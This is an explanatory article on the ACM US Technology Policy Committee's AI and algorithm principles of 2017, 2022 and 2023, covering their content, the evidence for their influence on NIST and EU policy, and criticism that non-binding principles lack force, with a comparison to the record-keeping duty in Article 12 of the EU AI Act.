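# The influence and criticism of the ACM US Technology Policy Committee's AI principles

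## The committee and its 2017 principles on algorithms

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international membership society of computing researchers and professionals, deals with American policymakers through its US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC). ACM gives the Turing Award and had 110,000 members in July 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *ACM Names Alison Derbenwick Miller as CEO*. The committee has no power to make rules, but it writes comments, legal briefs and statements. Its best-known advice on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of three short lists of principles: seven on algorithms in 2017, a revised list of nine in 2022, and a list for generative AI, which produces text or images, in 2023. None of the three is binding, so their influence and worth are open to argument.

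### Three bodies with similar names

According to its policy pages, ACM divides its policy work among three bodies. USTPC deals with policymakers in the United States, and the Europe Technology Policy Committee does the same in Europe. The Technology Policy Council sits above both, coordinates policy work worldwide, and publishes the TechBriefs, a series of short technical bulletins. A TechBrief is not a USTPC document, even when USTPC members write most of it, as they did with a 2024 bulletin on automated vehicles.

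ACM founded USTPC in the early 1990s as the US Public Policy Council, or USACM. The committee became prominent in the debates over cryptography and key escrow, the idea that a third party should hold copies of people's encryption keys. It was renamed in the summer of 2018. A July 2 press release, carried in Datanami's *Policy Arm of ACM Calls on Congress to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy* (2018), used the new name with the old abbreviation. Two weeks later, ACM SIGAI's *ACM Code of Ethics and USACM’s New Name* (2018), a notice from ACM's special interest group on AI, confirmed the change and introduced James Hendler of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute as chair. The notice already placed the committee under the Technology Policy Council, although ACM did not announce the council's formation to the press until September 2019, in a release preserved as Clarkson University's *Clarkson Professor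 Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019).

USACM issued the statement alone on January 12, 2017. The European committee then endorsed it, and the two committees reissued it jointly on May 25 with the seven principles unchanged. Later writers often credit both committees because of this joint release. ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) quotes ACM's policy director telling members that the endorsement would help expand "our policy and media impacts". The 2022 statement and the 2023 generative AI principles were joint US and European texts from the start.

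### Who sits on the committee and who approves its texts

Any ACM member in good standing can join a USTPC subcommittee if the chair agrees, but only as a non-voting member. About 200 people belonged by June 2024. They come from industry, universities and government, as do the committee's leaders. Larry Medsker, a research professor at George Washington University, succeeded an official of the National Science Foundation as chair in 2023, and his vice chair ran a cybersecurity consultancy, according to ACM's *Preeminent US Technology Policy Organization Announces New Leadership* (2023). The eight subcommittees cover AI and algorithms, accessibility, digital governance, intellectual property, law, privacy, security and voting.

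According to ACM, Medsker chaired the committee from 2023 to 2025. The ACM president appoints a chair in each odd-numbered year, so the current term began in 2025. ACM also lists Medsker on the committee's executive committee in 2025, which would fit a handover that year because the immediate past chair keeps a seat there.

Fewer people now approve the committee's statements than in 2017. At that time, a statement began in one of USACM's committees or working groups, and the full council then voted on it. The algorithms statement came from a working group on algorithmic accountability that the council had approved the previous June. By mid-2024, a small executive group and a larger secretariat, made up mostly of past chairs and subcommittee heads, decided the committee's positions. Under ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), a subcommittee writes the draft, the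 wider committee comments on it, and the executive committee and ACM's management give final approval. The executive committee's five regular members are the chair, the vice chair, the past chair and two members-at-large.

Medsker (2024) wrote in the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee* that the committee's positions reflect its own analysis and not necessarily ACM's. USACM attached a similar disclaimer to its 2017 press release. Anyone who cites the principles as the view of the world's computing profession is therefore claiming more than ACM does.

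Medsker (2023), in *AI Policy Matters*, describes ACM and its committee as "non-lobbying, and entirely apolitical". "Apolitical" here means staying out of party politics; the committee does ask public bodies for particular decisions. In 2020 it called for an immediate suspension of facial recognition by companies and governments wherever the technology would foreseeably harm people's established rights. It filed a Supreme Court brief in *Van Buren v. United States* urging a narrower reading of the main federal law against hacking, and it joined an open letter asking governors to keep internet voting out of the 2020 elections. ACM listed all three on a page that also called the committee's work apolitical. In May 2024 the committee backed mandatory regulations on digital accessibility. Most of its output is more routine. Of the eleven policy products in Medsker's report for the year to June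 2024, nine were comments or letters to federal agencies and White House offices.

### What the drafters wanted from the 2017 statement

USACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) is two pages long. Its preamble describes the use of algorithms in decisions about education, credit, healthcare and jobs, and gives three reasons outsiders may be unable to check such decisions: the method may be hard to explain, openness may cost too much or reveal trade secrets, and revealing the inputs may breach somebody's privacy. USACM said policymakers should hold institutions that use algorithms to the standards that already apply when humans make the decisions. It wanted developers to address the principles at every phase of a system's life, but only "to the extent necessary to minimize potential harms" while keeping the benefits, which leaves developers a good deal of discretion.

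Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, co-chaired the working group on algorithmic transparency and accountability. She wrote in *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls* (2020) that the seven principles were meant to enable more human oversight of systems, not to state specific ethics for them. Her reason was that cultures rank values differently when, for example, one person's well-being conflicts with society's. People who can inspect a system can compare it with whatever ethical standard they hold. A lender could therefore honor all seven principles and still lend by a rule that many people think unfair, but others would be able to see the rule and object to it.

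Her co-chair, Simson Garfinkel, made a similarly limited claim in American Scientist in late 2017, describing the principles as a framework for thinking, modeled on the fair information practices that privacy regulators had developed over forty years. He noted that they placed no limits on beneficial uses of algorithms. In ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), Stuart Shapiro, then USACM's chair, said that following the principles "cannot guarantee that there will be no biased algorithms or biased outputs", but he expected them to keep professionals alert to bias and show how to reduce the harm.

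### The seven principles and a rejected loan application

If a bank's statistical model rejects a woman's loan application and she thinks she should have qualified, how much the principles offer her depends on whom USACM addressed in each one and how firmly. USACM never used "must" or "shall" in the list. Its strongest verb was "should", and in places it wrote only "are encouraged to".

The awareness principle covers the most people. The owners, designers, builders and users of a system, and anyone else with a stake in it, "should be aware" of the biases it may contain and the harm these can do. At the bank, loan officers would know that a model can discriminate without seeing an applicant's race because, as Matthews points out, a zip code can stand in for it. The principle doesn't require anyone to act on this knowledge. In Communications of the ACM in 2017, the US and European committees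 explained awareness differently, as educating the public about how far decisions are automated. This version would do more for the applicant, who might otherwise never learn that the bank had used software to judge her application.

Access and redress is the only principle addressed to regulators, who "should encourage the adoption of mechanisms" through which people can question a decision and seek redress. A banking regulator would encourage lenders to open an appeals channel, which the applicant could use to have a mistaken refusal investigated and corrected. Her remedy depends on the regulator encouraging such a channel and the bank then adopting it. These channels matter a great deal when the data are bad. Matthews cites E-Verify, a US system (not an AI one) for checking whether employees may legally work. Legal workers lost roughly 130,000 jobs because of its errors between 2006 and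 2016, and many of the errors arose because employers gave people no chance to challenge or correct the information.

Under the accountability principle, institutions "should be held responsible" for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even if nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms produced their results. The sentence does not specify who should hold them responsible, though the preamble points to policymakers. The bank could not excuse its refusal by telling the applicant that the computer decided, or by sending her to the company that sold it the model, because the bank was the one using the model. If a human loan officer would have been wrong to refuse her on the same grounds, the bank was wrong to refuse her too.

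She probably wants an explanation most, but the principle on explanation has the weakest wording. Systems and institutions "are encouraged to produce explanations" of the procedure the algorithm follows and of the specific decision. She would learn how the model scores people in general and why it scored her as it did, perhaps because of a short credit history. USACM added that explanations matter particularly "in public policy contexts", which do not clearly include a private bank's lending. The two committees were firmer in Communications of the ACM, where they wrote that an algorithm's logic "must be communicable in human terms", however complex it is. Yet in the same article they treated the explanation of large neural networks, which learn their own rules from data, as a matter for further research. That difficulty helps explain why USACM made the bank accountable for the refusal even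 if it cannot explain it.

Under the data provenance principle, builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data (the past cases from which the model learned) and examine what biases the collection may have introduced. An investigator could then find out, for example, that the model had learned from decades of loans made mostly to men. The applicant herself might never see that description, because although USACM held that public scrutiny gives the best chance of correction, it accepted privacy, trade secrets and the risk of people gaming the system as grounds for restricting access to "qualified and authorized individuals". The principle also covers only training data, so it would not help her if the bank's file wrongly showed an unpaid debt against her name. Matthews counts letting people inspect and correct the data about themselves as an important level of transparency.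 None of the seven principles explicitly calls for this, though the one on access and redress comes closest.

A system is auditable if its models, data and decisions are recorded so that others can examine them later. USACM wanted such records for "cases where harm is suspected". If the applicant suspected discrimination, an auditor could retrieve the version of the model that ran on the day she applied, the data it received about her and the result. Without those records, nobody could reconstruct what happened if the bank had since replaced the model. USACM did not say who should keep the records, who should audit them, or whether an applicant like her could ask for an audit.

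The principle on validation and testing applies to institutions. They "should use rigorous methods" to validate their models, document the results, and routinely test for discriminatory harm, but they "are encouraged", rather than told, to publish what they find. The bank would have checked whether its model wrongly refused women more often than men, possibly before the applicant applied, but she might not see the figures. Matthews passes on a warning from the machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana that deleting sex or race from the data before training, though it may seem prudent, makes it harder to tell whether the model still discriminates and harder to fix it if it does. Caruana advises leaving those attributes in during training and afterwards removing what the model learned from them, although he notes that European data protection law may make this more difficult.

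The items on this list that benefit the applicant depend on a bank, a builder or a regulator deciding to provide them. The two committees thought this could happen through industry self-regulation or legislation. In their experience, self-regulation was possible only once there was a consensus on standards, and they hoped the principles would contribute to one. They also offered the seven principles as a possible starting point for legislation if policymakers decided to regulate, much as the Code of Fair Information Practices had been for decades of privacy regulation around the world.

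## Who has cited the principles, and to what effect

European science advisers, a US standards agency and academic researchers have all cited ACM's principles, but none of these citations shows that a rule changed as a result. The citations also differ in how strongly they suggest influence. An official who lists the principles as a reference may have read little more than the title. A writer who discusses them has at least considered them, and one who copies their wording has made some use of them. The strongest evidence would be a regulation or law whose drafting history shows that it drew on the principles.

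The committee has made several submissions of its own, but these don't count as uptake by others. In March 2022, for example, *Comments in Response to RFI* (Matthews, 2022) recommended the 2017 statement, attached in full, to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was updating the national plan for AI research. The comments called for the plan to set stricter standards for systems with a greater effect on people's lives, however simple the algorithm or small the company behind it.

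### A European report and a file in Maryland

In 2017 ACM announced on USACM's web page that the European Commission's top scientific advisers had cited the algorithm principles in a report on cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity in the European Digital Single Market* (2017), by the Commission's High Level Group of Scientific Advisors, mentions the principles in an annex but does not use them to support any of its ten recommendations. The mention is in a summary of a meeting held in Brussels on February 13, 2017, where about thirty representatives of businesses, consumer groups and other organizations commented on the draft findings. Many of those present welcomed the advisers' emphasis on fundamental rights and transparency, partly because it could help to eliminate discriminatory practices built into algorithms, and somebody cited ACM's principles on that point.

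The advisers did not record who cited the principles. Their list of experts and stakeholders consulted includes two people from ACM's European arm, so the citation may have come from ACM itself. USACM issued the statement late in the advisers' work, nineteen days before they presented their preliminary findings to the Commission on January 31.

The report made slightly more use of another ACM document, a 2016 white paper on cybersecurity by ACM's European committee. The advisers' reference list includes the white paper but not the principles, and a footnote refers readers to the white paper for recommendations on training. ACM's announcement mentioned both documents in the same sentence, as if the advisers had treated them alike.

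The Maryland legislature's website holds a copy of the 2017 statement in a file of testimony from 2022. The file contains only USACM's two pages, with no bill number, witness's name or argument about Maryland law. Somebody evidently thought the statement was still worth showing to legislators five years after it came out, but that person could have been an ACM member, and the file doesn't show what the legislators did with it.

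### The committee's advice to NIST

The committee's dealings with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are much better documented. In the summer of 2021 NIST, a US agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods, asked for advice on a planned AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The ACM US Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021) was a single page with the 2017 statement attached. The committee recommended the statement and ACM's code of ethics, wrote that both could be "of foundational benefit" to the project, and offered further help, but it did not suggest any text for the framework.

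After NIST published a concept paper that December, Baeza-Yates, Chen and colleagues gave more detailed advice in *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper*. They wrote as individuals, although most of the seven belonged to USTPC's subcommittee on AI and algorithms. They worried that a voluntary framework would not be enough. They argued that companies often adopt AI to make decisions faster, while managing the risks to other people costs money and slows those decisions down. They compared AI with food and medicines, for which governments set standards because consumers cannot inspect the products themselves.

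The group proposed that NIST sort AI systems into tiers. Systems that could endanger human life would be in the top tier, and those used in regulated areas such as hiring, credit and housing would be just below. NIST would set more prescriptive standards for both. A bank's model for judging loan applications, for example, would face requirements for testing, audits, records of where its data came from, and ways for applicants to question a refusal and seek redress. All four requirements come from the 2017 principles, and the group kept some of the original wording, including the phrase "in cases where harm is suspected". If NIST could not require these measures, the group wanted organizations at least to disclose which ones they had taken.

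NIST published the framework in January 2023, and it remained voluntary. The Playbook, a companion guide that suggests ways to apply the framework, cites ACM's 2022 statement, not the 2017 one that the committee had recommended. NIST's *Measure*, the part of the Playbook on measuring AI risks, lists the 2022 statement under two pieces of guidance. The first, on choosing what to measure, has seven references, among them a standard for testing software and two papers on the behavior of language models. The second, on checking whether the measurements still work, has five references, two of which are general textbooks on machine learning.

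NIST credits the 2022 statement to ACM's Technology Policy Council but doesn't explain what it drew from the statement. The Playbook lists it alongside textbooks, so it looks like recommended reading. NIST may remove it from the list, because it is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards.

The wording of NIST's framework is only weak evidence that the ACM principles had a larger influence on it. NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI include accountability, explainability, validity and the management of harmful bias, which have counterparts in the 2017 principles. NIST's list of characteristics also includes safety, security and privacy, which are not among ACM's seven principles, and leaves out data provenance, auditability and redress, which are. The two lists therefore overlap mostly in terms that many other groups were using, and not in the more unusual parts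 of ACM's list.

The Playbook has more in common with the comments from Baeza-Yates and colleagues. They noted that developers often reuse data and models made for other contexts, and they asked NIST to address how to check such components. The Playbook recommends monitoring training data, models developed for other contexts and reused components. Baeza-Yates and colleagues also suggested guidance for risks that nobody can measure, and NIST tells organizations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure.

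These similarities are specific enough to make some influence plausible, but they don't prove it, since NIST was consulting the public and the reuse of components is a familiar problem in software. If the comments did have an effect, it would have come from their new advice, because the 2017 statement doesn't mention reused models or risks that nobody can measure.

On other points, NIST's version is weaker than what the group asked for. Baeza-Yates and colleagues wanted organizations to be required to involve affected communities in identifying risks. NIST asks organizations to consult those communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a bank could decide it didn't need to consult any loan applicants. The group also wanted NIST to encourage third-party testing. The framework calls for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not the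 system's front-line developers, so a company could use its own staff.

Some of the committee's ideas may also have reached NIST through Matthews, one of the 2017 drafters. The Playbook cites a 2022 paper on evidence for trustworthy AI that she wrote with two colleagues for IEEE-USA, the American branch of an engineers' association. NIST could have learned from her without using anything ACM published.

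### Scholars and surveys of principles

Scholars have paid more attention to what the principles contain. Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, went through all seven in "Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (*UCLA Law Review*, 2019). She argued that American legislators were reluctant to deal with algorithmic bias and that some of the remedy would have to come from industry. She discussed codes of conduct, statements of a system's likely effects on people, and protection for whistleblowers. The ACM principles were one of her main examples of self-regulation by a profession.

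She thought such principles would have to spread beyond computing, to professional organizations in fields such as health and finance, and that they "require regulatory participation to be most effective", but she considered them worth taking seriously even without it. To discuss how companies might put such ideas into practice, she drew on environmental impact statements and a different list, the Principles for Accountable Algorithms, which also came with questions for developers to ask at each stage of a project.

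Katyal also altered one of the principles in summarizing it, though she discussed the statement at some length. In her version of accountability, individuals are responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use, whereas USACM placed that responsibility on institutions. By her account, a rejected loan applicant would hold the loan officer who ran the software responsible, rather than the bank.

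A year earlier, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) had surveyed 27 sets of AI principles, including ACM's. Thirteen came from universities, nonprofits and similar groups, four from governments and ten from industry. The researchers, based in Beijing, chose keywords for ten topics, such as fairness, privacy and accountability, and used a language model trained on news text to find words of similar meaning. They then counted how many topics each set covered.

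The survey shows that researchers regarded ACM's statement as part of the field by 2018, but its method could not reveal who had borrowed from whom. The method also counted both "explainable" and "audit" towards transparency, which merged two of ACM's separate principles into one topic. Zeng and colleagues argued for combining the sets of principles rather than adopting any one directly, since each had its own emphasis.

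One of their results is weak evidence against early influence on governments. The government sets of principles mentioned accountability significantly less often than those from the academic and nonprofit group, which included ACM's, but the sample had only four government documents.

### Why similar wording proves little

A government document that uses the words "accountability", "transparency" and "audit" did not necessarily take them from ACM, because they were available from many other sources. Zeng and colleagues collected 27 sets of principles and observed that those from different organizations usually share a vocabulary. Thirteen of the sets, including ACM's, date from 2017, and two are older. The engineers' association IEEE released a long report on ethical design in December 2016, a month before USACM issued its statement.

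Wording shared with the ACM principles is evidence of their influence only if that wording would have been unlikely otherwise. If nearly every group writing about AI calls for accountability, the word's appearance in a new document is weak evidence that its drafters had read ACM's list.

Many of these ideas also shared a source in the fair information practices of privacy law, which Garfinkel named as the model for the 2017 principles. Those practices had long included people's right to see and correct records about themselves, so an official who had worked on privacy could arrive at something like ACM's principle on access and redress without knowing about ACM's.

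The same people often worked on several lists of principles. Katyal names Nicholas Diakopoulos as the first author of the Principles for Accountable Algorithms, which call for responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. Diakopoulos later joined USTPC's AI subcommittee and was one of the seven people who commented on NIST's concept paper. When two texts by overlapping groups of experts agree, it is hard to tell which influenced the other, or whether both record what those experts already thought.

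The principles' influence is harder to trace when an agency consults the public. In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for views on AI accountability and received more than 1,440 comments. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) recommended independent evaluations of high-risk systems and fuller disclosure about training data and testing. Both recommendations resemble parts of the 2017 statement, but the report also listed independent evaluation and better information among the areas of significant agreement between commenters. Because so many commenters asked for the same things, the recommendations don't show whose requests influenced the agency.

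Groups can also use the same word for different aims. Zeng and colleagues noted that some groups want transparency to check a system for unfairness, while others want it to keep the system safe and under control. USACM was mainly concerned with bias and error in decisions about individuals. A rule requiring developers to report dangerous malfunctions might use the word "transparency" but be unrelated to that concern.

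More distinctive wording would be better evidence of influence. The 2017 statement refers to people "adversely affected by algorithmically informed decisions", a phrase that two drafters would be unlikely to invent separately. Baeza-Yates and colleagues repeated it in their comments to NIST, but they were presenting the committee's own ideas. If the phrase appeared in a regulation, the agency's records might show where it came from.

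### The claim about health care, finance and infrastructure

Medsker, the former USTPC chair, has claimed broader influence for the committee. In AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026), he and AIhub editor Ella Scallan described the committee's position that systems must be explainable to be fair. They wrote that its guidance "influenced policy discussions across healthcare, finance, and critical infrastructure" and that transparency became a necessary condition for deploying AI in those fields.

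The article gives no citation for this claim and names no rule, agency, hearing or official. Elsewhere, its citations for the committee's work all lead to a single reference, for the committee's 2025 policy products. It mentions neither the 2022 statement nor the 2023 generative AI principles by name, so it is not evidence that anyone was using those texts.

Medsker's claim that the guidance influenced discussions is modest and may well be true. He was in a good position to know whom the committee had talked to. But he had led the committee, and he was describing its success in the newsletter of ACM's special interest group on AI. The claim would be more convincing if it came from a health official or bank regulator who had used the guidance.

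The claim that transparency became a condition of deployment is stronger and easier to check. A binding condition would normally appear in a rule, license or contract. US agencies usually explain new regulations in writing and respond to the main comments they received, so a reader could look there for the committee's name. Medsker and Scallan pointed to no such document. They also wrote in that article that the United States prioritized deregulation and fast innovation over responsible AI in 2025, which makes a new federal transparency requirement across three large sectors less likely.

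They reported that USTPC had warned about chatbots manipulating minors and that UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, shared the concern. The UNICEF guidance they cited is from 2024, before the committee's 2025 documents, so UNICEF cannot have taken its position from those documents.

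## The objection that principles do not bind, and the revisions of 2022 and 2023

A bank can ignore ACM's principles when it rejects a loan applicant, and ACM can do nothing about it. More citations would not make the principles binding; someone with legal power would have to turn them into rules. Critics have made the same complaint about AI principles in general, and some add that such lists help companies delay laws that would bind them.

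### Why critics doubt that principles work

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles or values for AI. Many had settled on something close to the four principles of medical ethics, so in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked what had made principles useful in medicine. He identified four supports that AI development lacks.

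Doctors broadly share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. A developer who builds a lending model works for a company whose main duty is to its shareholders, and nobody on the project owes the loan applicant a comparable duty. The medical profession also has a long history in which scandals led to firmer rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. Ethics committees and professional boards turn medicine's general principles into guidance for particular cases, and Mittelstadt found no proven method for doing this in AI development. Finally, a patient can sue a negligent doctor, who may also lose the license to practice, while most software developers are not licensed at all.

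Without such institutions, each developer decides what a vague principle means. If two banks promise fair lending, one might approve men and women at the same rate while the other applies a single cutoff score to everybody, and each could sincerely call the other unfair. Mittelstadt argued that words like "fairness" and "dignity" hide such disagreements until somebody has to put them into practice. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) similarly found that AI guidelines converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but differed on what these meant, whom they concerned and how to carry them out. Principles can also conflict. Publishing a model's training data helps outsiders find bias in it but may expose the people the data describe, and developers have no accepted ranking for deciding which concern should give way.

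In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major guidelines and asked whether they affect decisions in AI. His short answer was "No, most often not." He worried that people who break them face no penalty beyond some loss of reputation or perhaps of membership in a professional body. He thought this weakness was part of the appeal for companies, which can point to their own guidelines as a sign that legislators need not act. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) called self-regulation laudable in principle. But he held that governments cannot leave human rights to rules that are non-binding and often too abstract to give detailed guidance. He wanted better enforcement of existing discrimination and data protection law, and thought new sector-specific rules were probably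 needed too.

These critics say little about ACM and less about its policy committee. Mittelstadt discusses ACM's Code of Ethics for computing professionals and finds it short, theoretical and lacking in specific norms. He adds that ACM's only formal sanction is expulsion, which does not stop anyone from writing software. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) repeats the point about ACM's lack of power and calls for regulation that learns from bioethics. Hagendorff left the 2017 statement out of the 21 guidelines he reviewed, and Zuiderveen Borgesius doesn't list it among his examples of self-regulation.

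Their general argument still applies to the committee's statements. ACM's members are individuals, so it cannot even expel the bank. Mittelstadt also objected that AI ethics tends to blame individual developers for the failures of organizations, but this complaint fits the Code better than the statements, because USACM addressed several of its 2017 principles to institutions.

### An experiment with ACM's Code of Ethics

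Mittelstadt, Hagendorff, and Corrêa and colleagues all cite an experiment reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM Code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

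Participants then read eleven short dilemmas and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers based many of the dilemmas on questions that developers had posted online about topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Two resembled recent scandals, including Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests. Seeing the Code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. In a release from NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill called it admirable for ACM to maintain a code, but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behavior.

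Some later writers have made the result sound stronger than it is. Hagendorff reports that codes "do not change the behavior of professionals", and Mittelstadt cites the experiment as evidence about day-to-day decisions. But the researchers asked people what they would do and did not observe them at work. The groups were also small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect. On one dilemma about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who had seen the Code chose the same action, compared with 28 of the 56 who had not, and even that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing eleven dilemmas.

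Research outside computing is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier studies of simulated decisions, of which six found fewer unethical choices when a code was present and two found no significant effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that found codes affected behavior only when organizations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

This evidence is indirect, because neither McNamara's team nor the critics who cite its experiment tested the committee's statements. The Code is meant to guide individuals, and an article in Communications of the ACM on its revision describes it as help with decisions in complex situations, not a rigid set of rules. USACM's awareness principle similarly relies on people who know about bias to act differently, so the experiment gives some reason to doubt that awareness alone achieves much. The principles on auditing and testing depend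 on whether an institution keeps records and runs tests, which an experiment on developers' intentions cannot settle.

The researchers did find one hint of what might work better than a code. Of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, none had said they would write software to cheat a test, and students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to. But the researchers had not chosen at random who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may have been more scrupulous to begin with.

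### What the committees changed in 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the US and European committees published a revised list of nine principles, *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, with Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022) as lead authors. The revision keeps much of the old wording but places more demands on governments. It does not cite the critics or attribute the changes to criticism.

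In 2017 USACM had urged policymakers to hold institutions to the standards that apply to human decisions. Baeza-Yates and Matthews added that policymakers "should mandate that audit trails be used". They argued that market forces are unlikely to make companies properly balance risks to other people when doing so conflicts with the companies' own interests. They therefore considered public policy necessary "to require, or at least encourage" impact assessments, explainability and auditability. That wording would allow a government to encourage these measures without requiring them.

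They also proposed tiers like those in the comments to NIST, with stricter transparency requirements for systems that have a greater impact, such as the bank's lending model.

Four of the nine principles cover matters that had no separate principle in 2017: the competence and authority of a system's designers, security and privacy, maintenance, and environmental impact. The competence principle has some of the firmest wording. Legal and ethical assessments "must be conducted" to confirm that a system's risks are proportional to the problem it addresses, and a footnote rules out projects with no clear scientific basis, such as inferring personality from photographs of faces. Independent checks "should be required" for systems with a critical impact on life and well-being.

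Baeza-Yates and Matthews also closed a gap on trade secrets. Under their statement, a company may still cite trade secrets as a reason to give only qualified people access, but not to limit scrutiny by third parties. They said developers should drop terms of service that discourage outsiders from publishing their test results. They also warned against using transparency to legitimize a system or shift responsibility to others, which is close to Hagendorff's worry about ethics as public relations.

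The wording on explanations and redress is as soft as before. Baeza-Yates and Matthews call the principles "inspirational in launching discussions" and leave liability to law and public policy. They acknowledge that goals can conflict. In some health care applications, for example, missing a sick patient can be much worse than a false alarm, while in criminal justice a false positive may put an innocent person in prison. But they leave professionals to settle such trade-offs by using their own knowledge and consulting the people affected. Mittelstadt's complaint about hidden conflict therefore has less force here, though a rejected applicant still could not tell from the text which trade-off the bank should have made.

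The committees addressed systems such as ChatGPT in their 2023 generative AI principles, which ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023) dates to June 27. They wrote that no high-risk AI system should operate without clear and adequate safeguards. In BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023), Matthews, again one of the authors, gave writing a poem and polishing text on a subject the user knows well enough to check as examples of less worrying uses. The authors thought certain high-risk uses needed regulation in the United States.

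The 2023 text also suggests a hierarchy of risk levels, from unacceptable to minimal, according to *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the European Union's AI law, describes a similar scale. The Commission proposed that law in 2021, so if either side borrowed from the other, ACM's committees probably borrowed from the Commission.

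### Auditability in ACM's texts and in European law

The AI Act also requires record-keeping (Article 12), so auditability is a good test of how ACM's wording compares with binding law.

| Text | Who must act | What they record | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 statement | Nobody named | Models, algorithms, data and decisions | Nobody named | None |
| 2022 statement | Managers; policymakers should mandate audit trails | The same items, so that auditors can replicate results | No auditor named; outsiders can review auditing strategies | None |
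| 2023 generative AI principles | Providers of generative AI | Models, algorithms, data and outputs, where possible | No auditor named | None |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems; users of the systems keep logs | Events over the system's lifetime | Public authorities | Fines, once the duty applies |

Baeza-Yates and Matthews gave managers the job of keeping records, which USACM had left unassigned. They extended auditing from suspected harm to alleged harm, so a complaint from the loan applicant could be enough to justify an audit. They also called for public policies that clarify where audit trails are kept and who has access to them. In 2023 the committees gave the duty of keeping records to providers, but only where possible and with due regard for privacy. There is a case for the privacy condition, since chatbots can receive very personal messages, but a provider could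 excuse poor records by claiming that better ones weren't possible.

Article 12 is much firmer. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use, according to Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The Commission lists credit scoring that could deny people a loan as a high-risk use, so the supplier of a European bank's lending model would have to build in logging. Organizations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP.

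Article 12 is narrower than ACM's principle in one respect, because it covers only what happens while a system runs, whereas ACM's committees also wanted records of the models and data behind it. Engineering guidance from the aai-institute notes that the Act also gives no specific instructions on which data to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from poor oversight. A bank's log might show the model's score and the refusal, but not whether the loan officer considered overruling the model. Making a duty binding therefore does not remove the vagueness that critics find in principles.

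The Act relies on technical standards to fill in much of this detail, and the standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone its high-risk rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the record-keeping duty will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most of the chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, but regulators cannot yet fine anyone for breaking Article 12.

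*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment merely bought Brussels more time. In December 2026, Article 12 therefore gives the bank's European applicant no more protection than ACM's principles do, although that should change from a set date.

### How far the objection holds against ACM

An advisory committee cannot make law, so it is unfair to fault ACM's texts simply for having no penalties. A better test is whether the committee asks those who can make law to do so. The 2017 statement does poorly on this test because the committees were content with either self-regulation or legislation. The 2022 statement does better because it calls for mandatory audit trails and explains why companies will not do enough by themselves. A company would also find it hard to cite the 2022 statement honestly as a reason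 to put off regulation.

Principles can also supply wording for law, and Zuiderveen Borgesius accepted that they might inspire lawmakers. No known citation of ACM's principles shows a lawmaker using them this way. Auditors could also use principles. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) acknowledges that critics have found AI principles vague, but proposes that a company's internal auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before release. A bank that had adopted ACM's list could then fail its own audit, if its managers let the auditors report honestly and acted on the findings.

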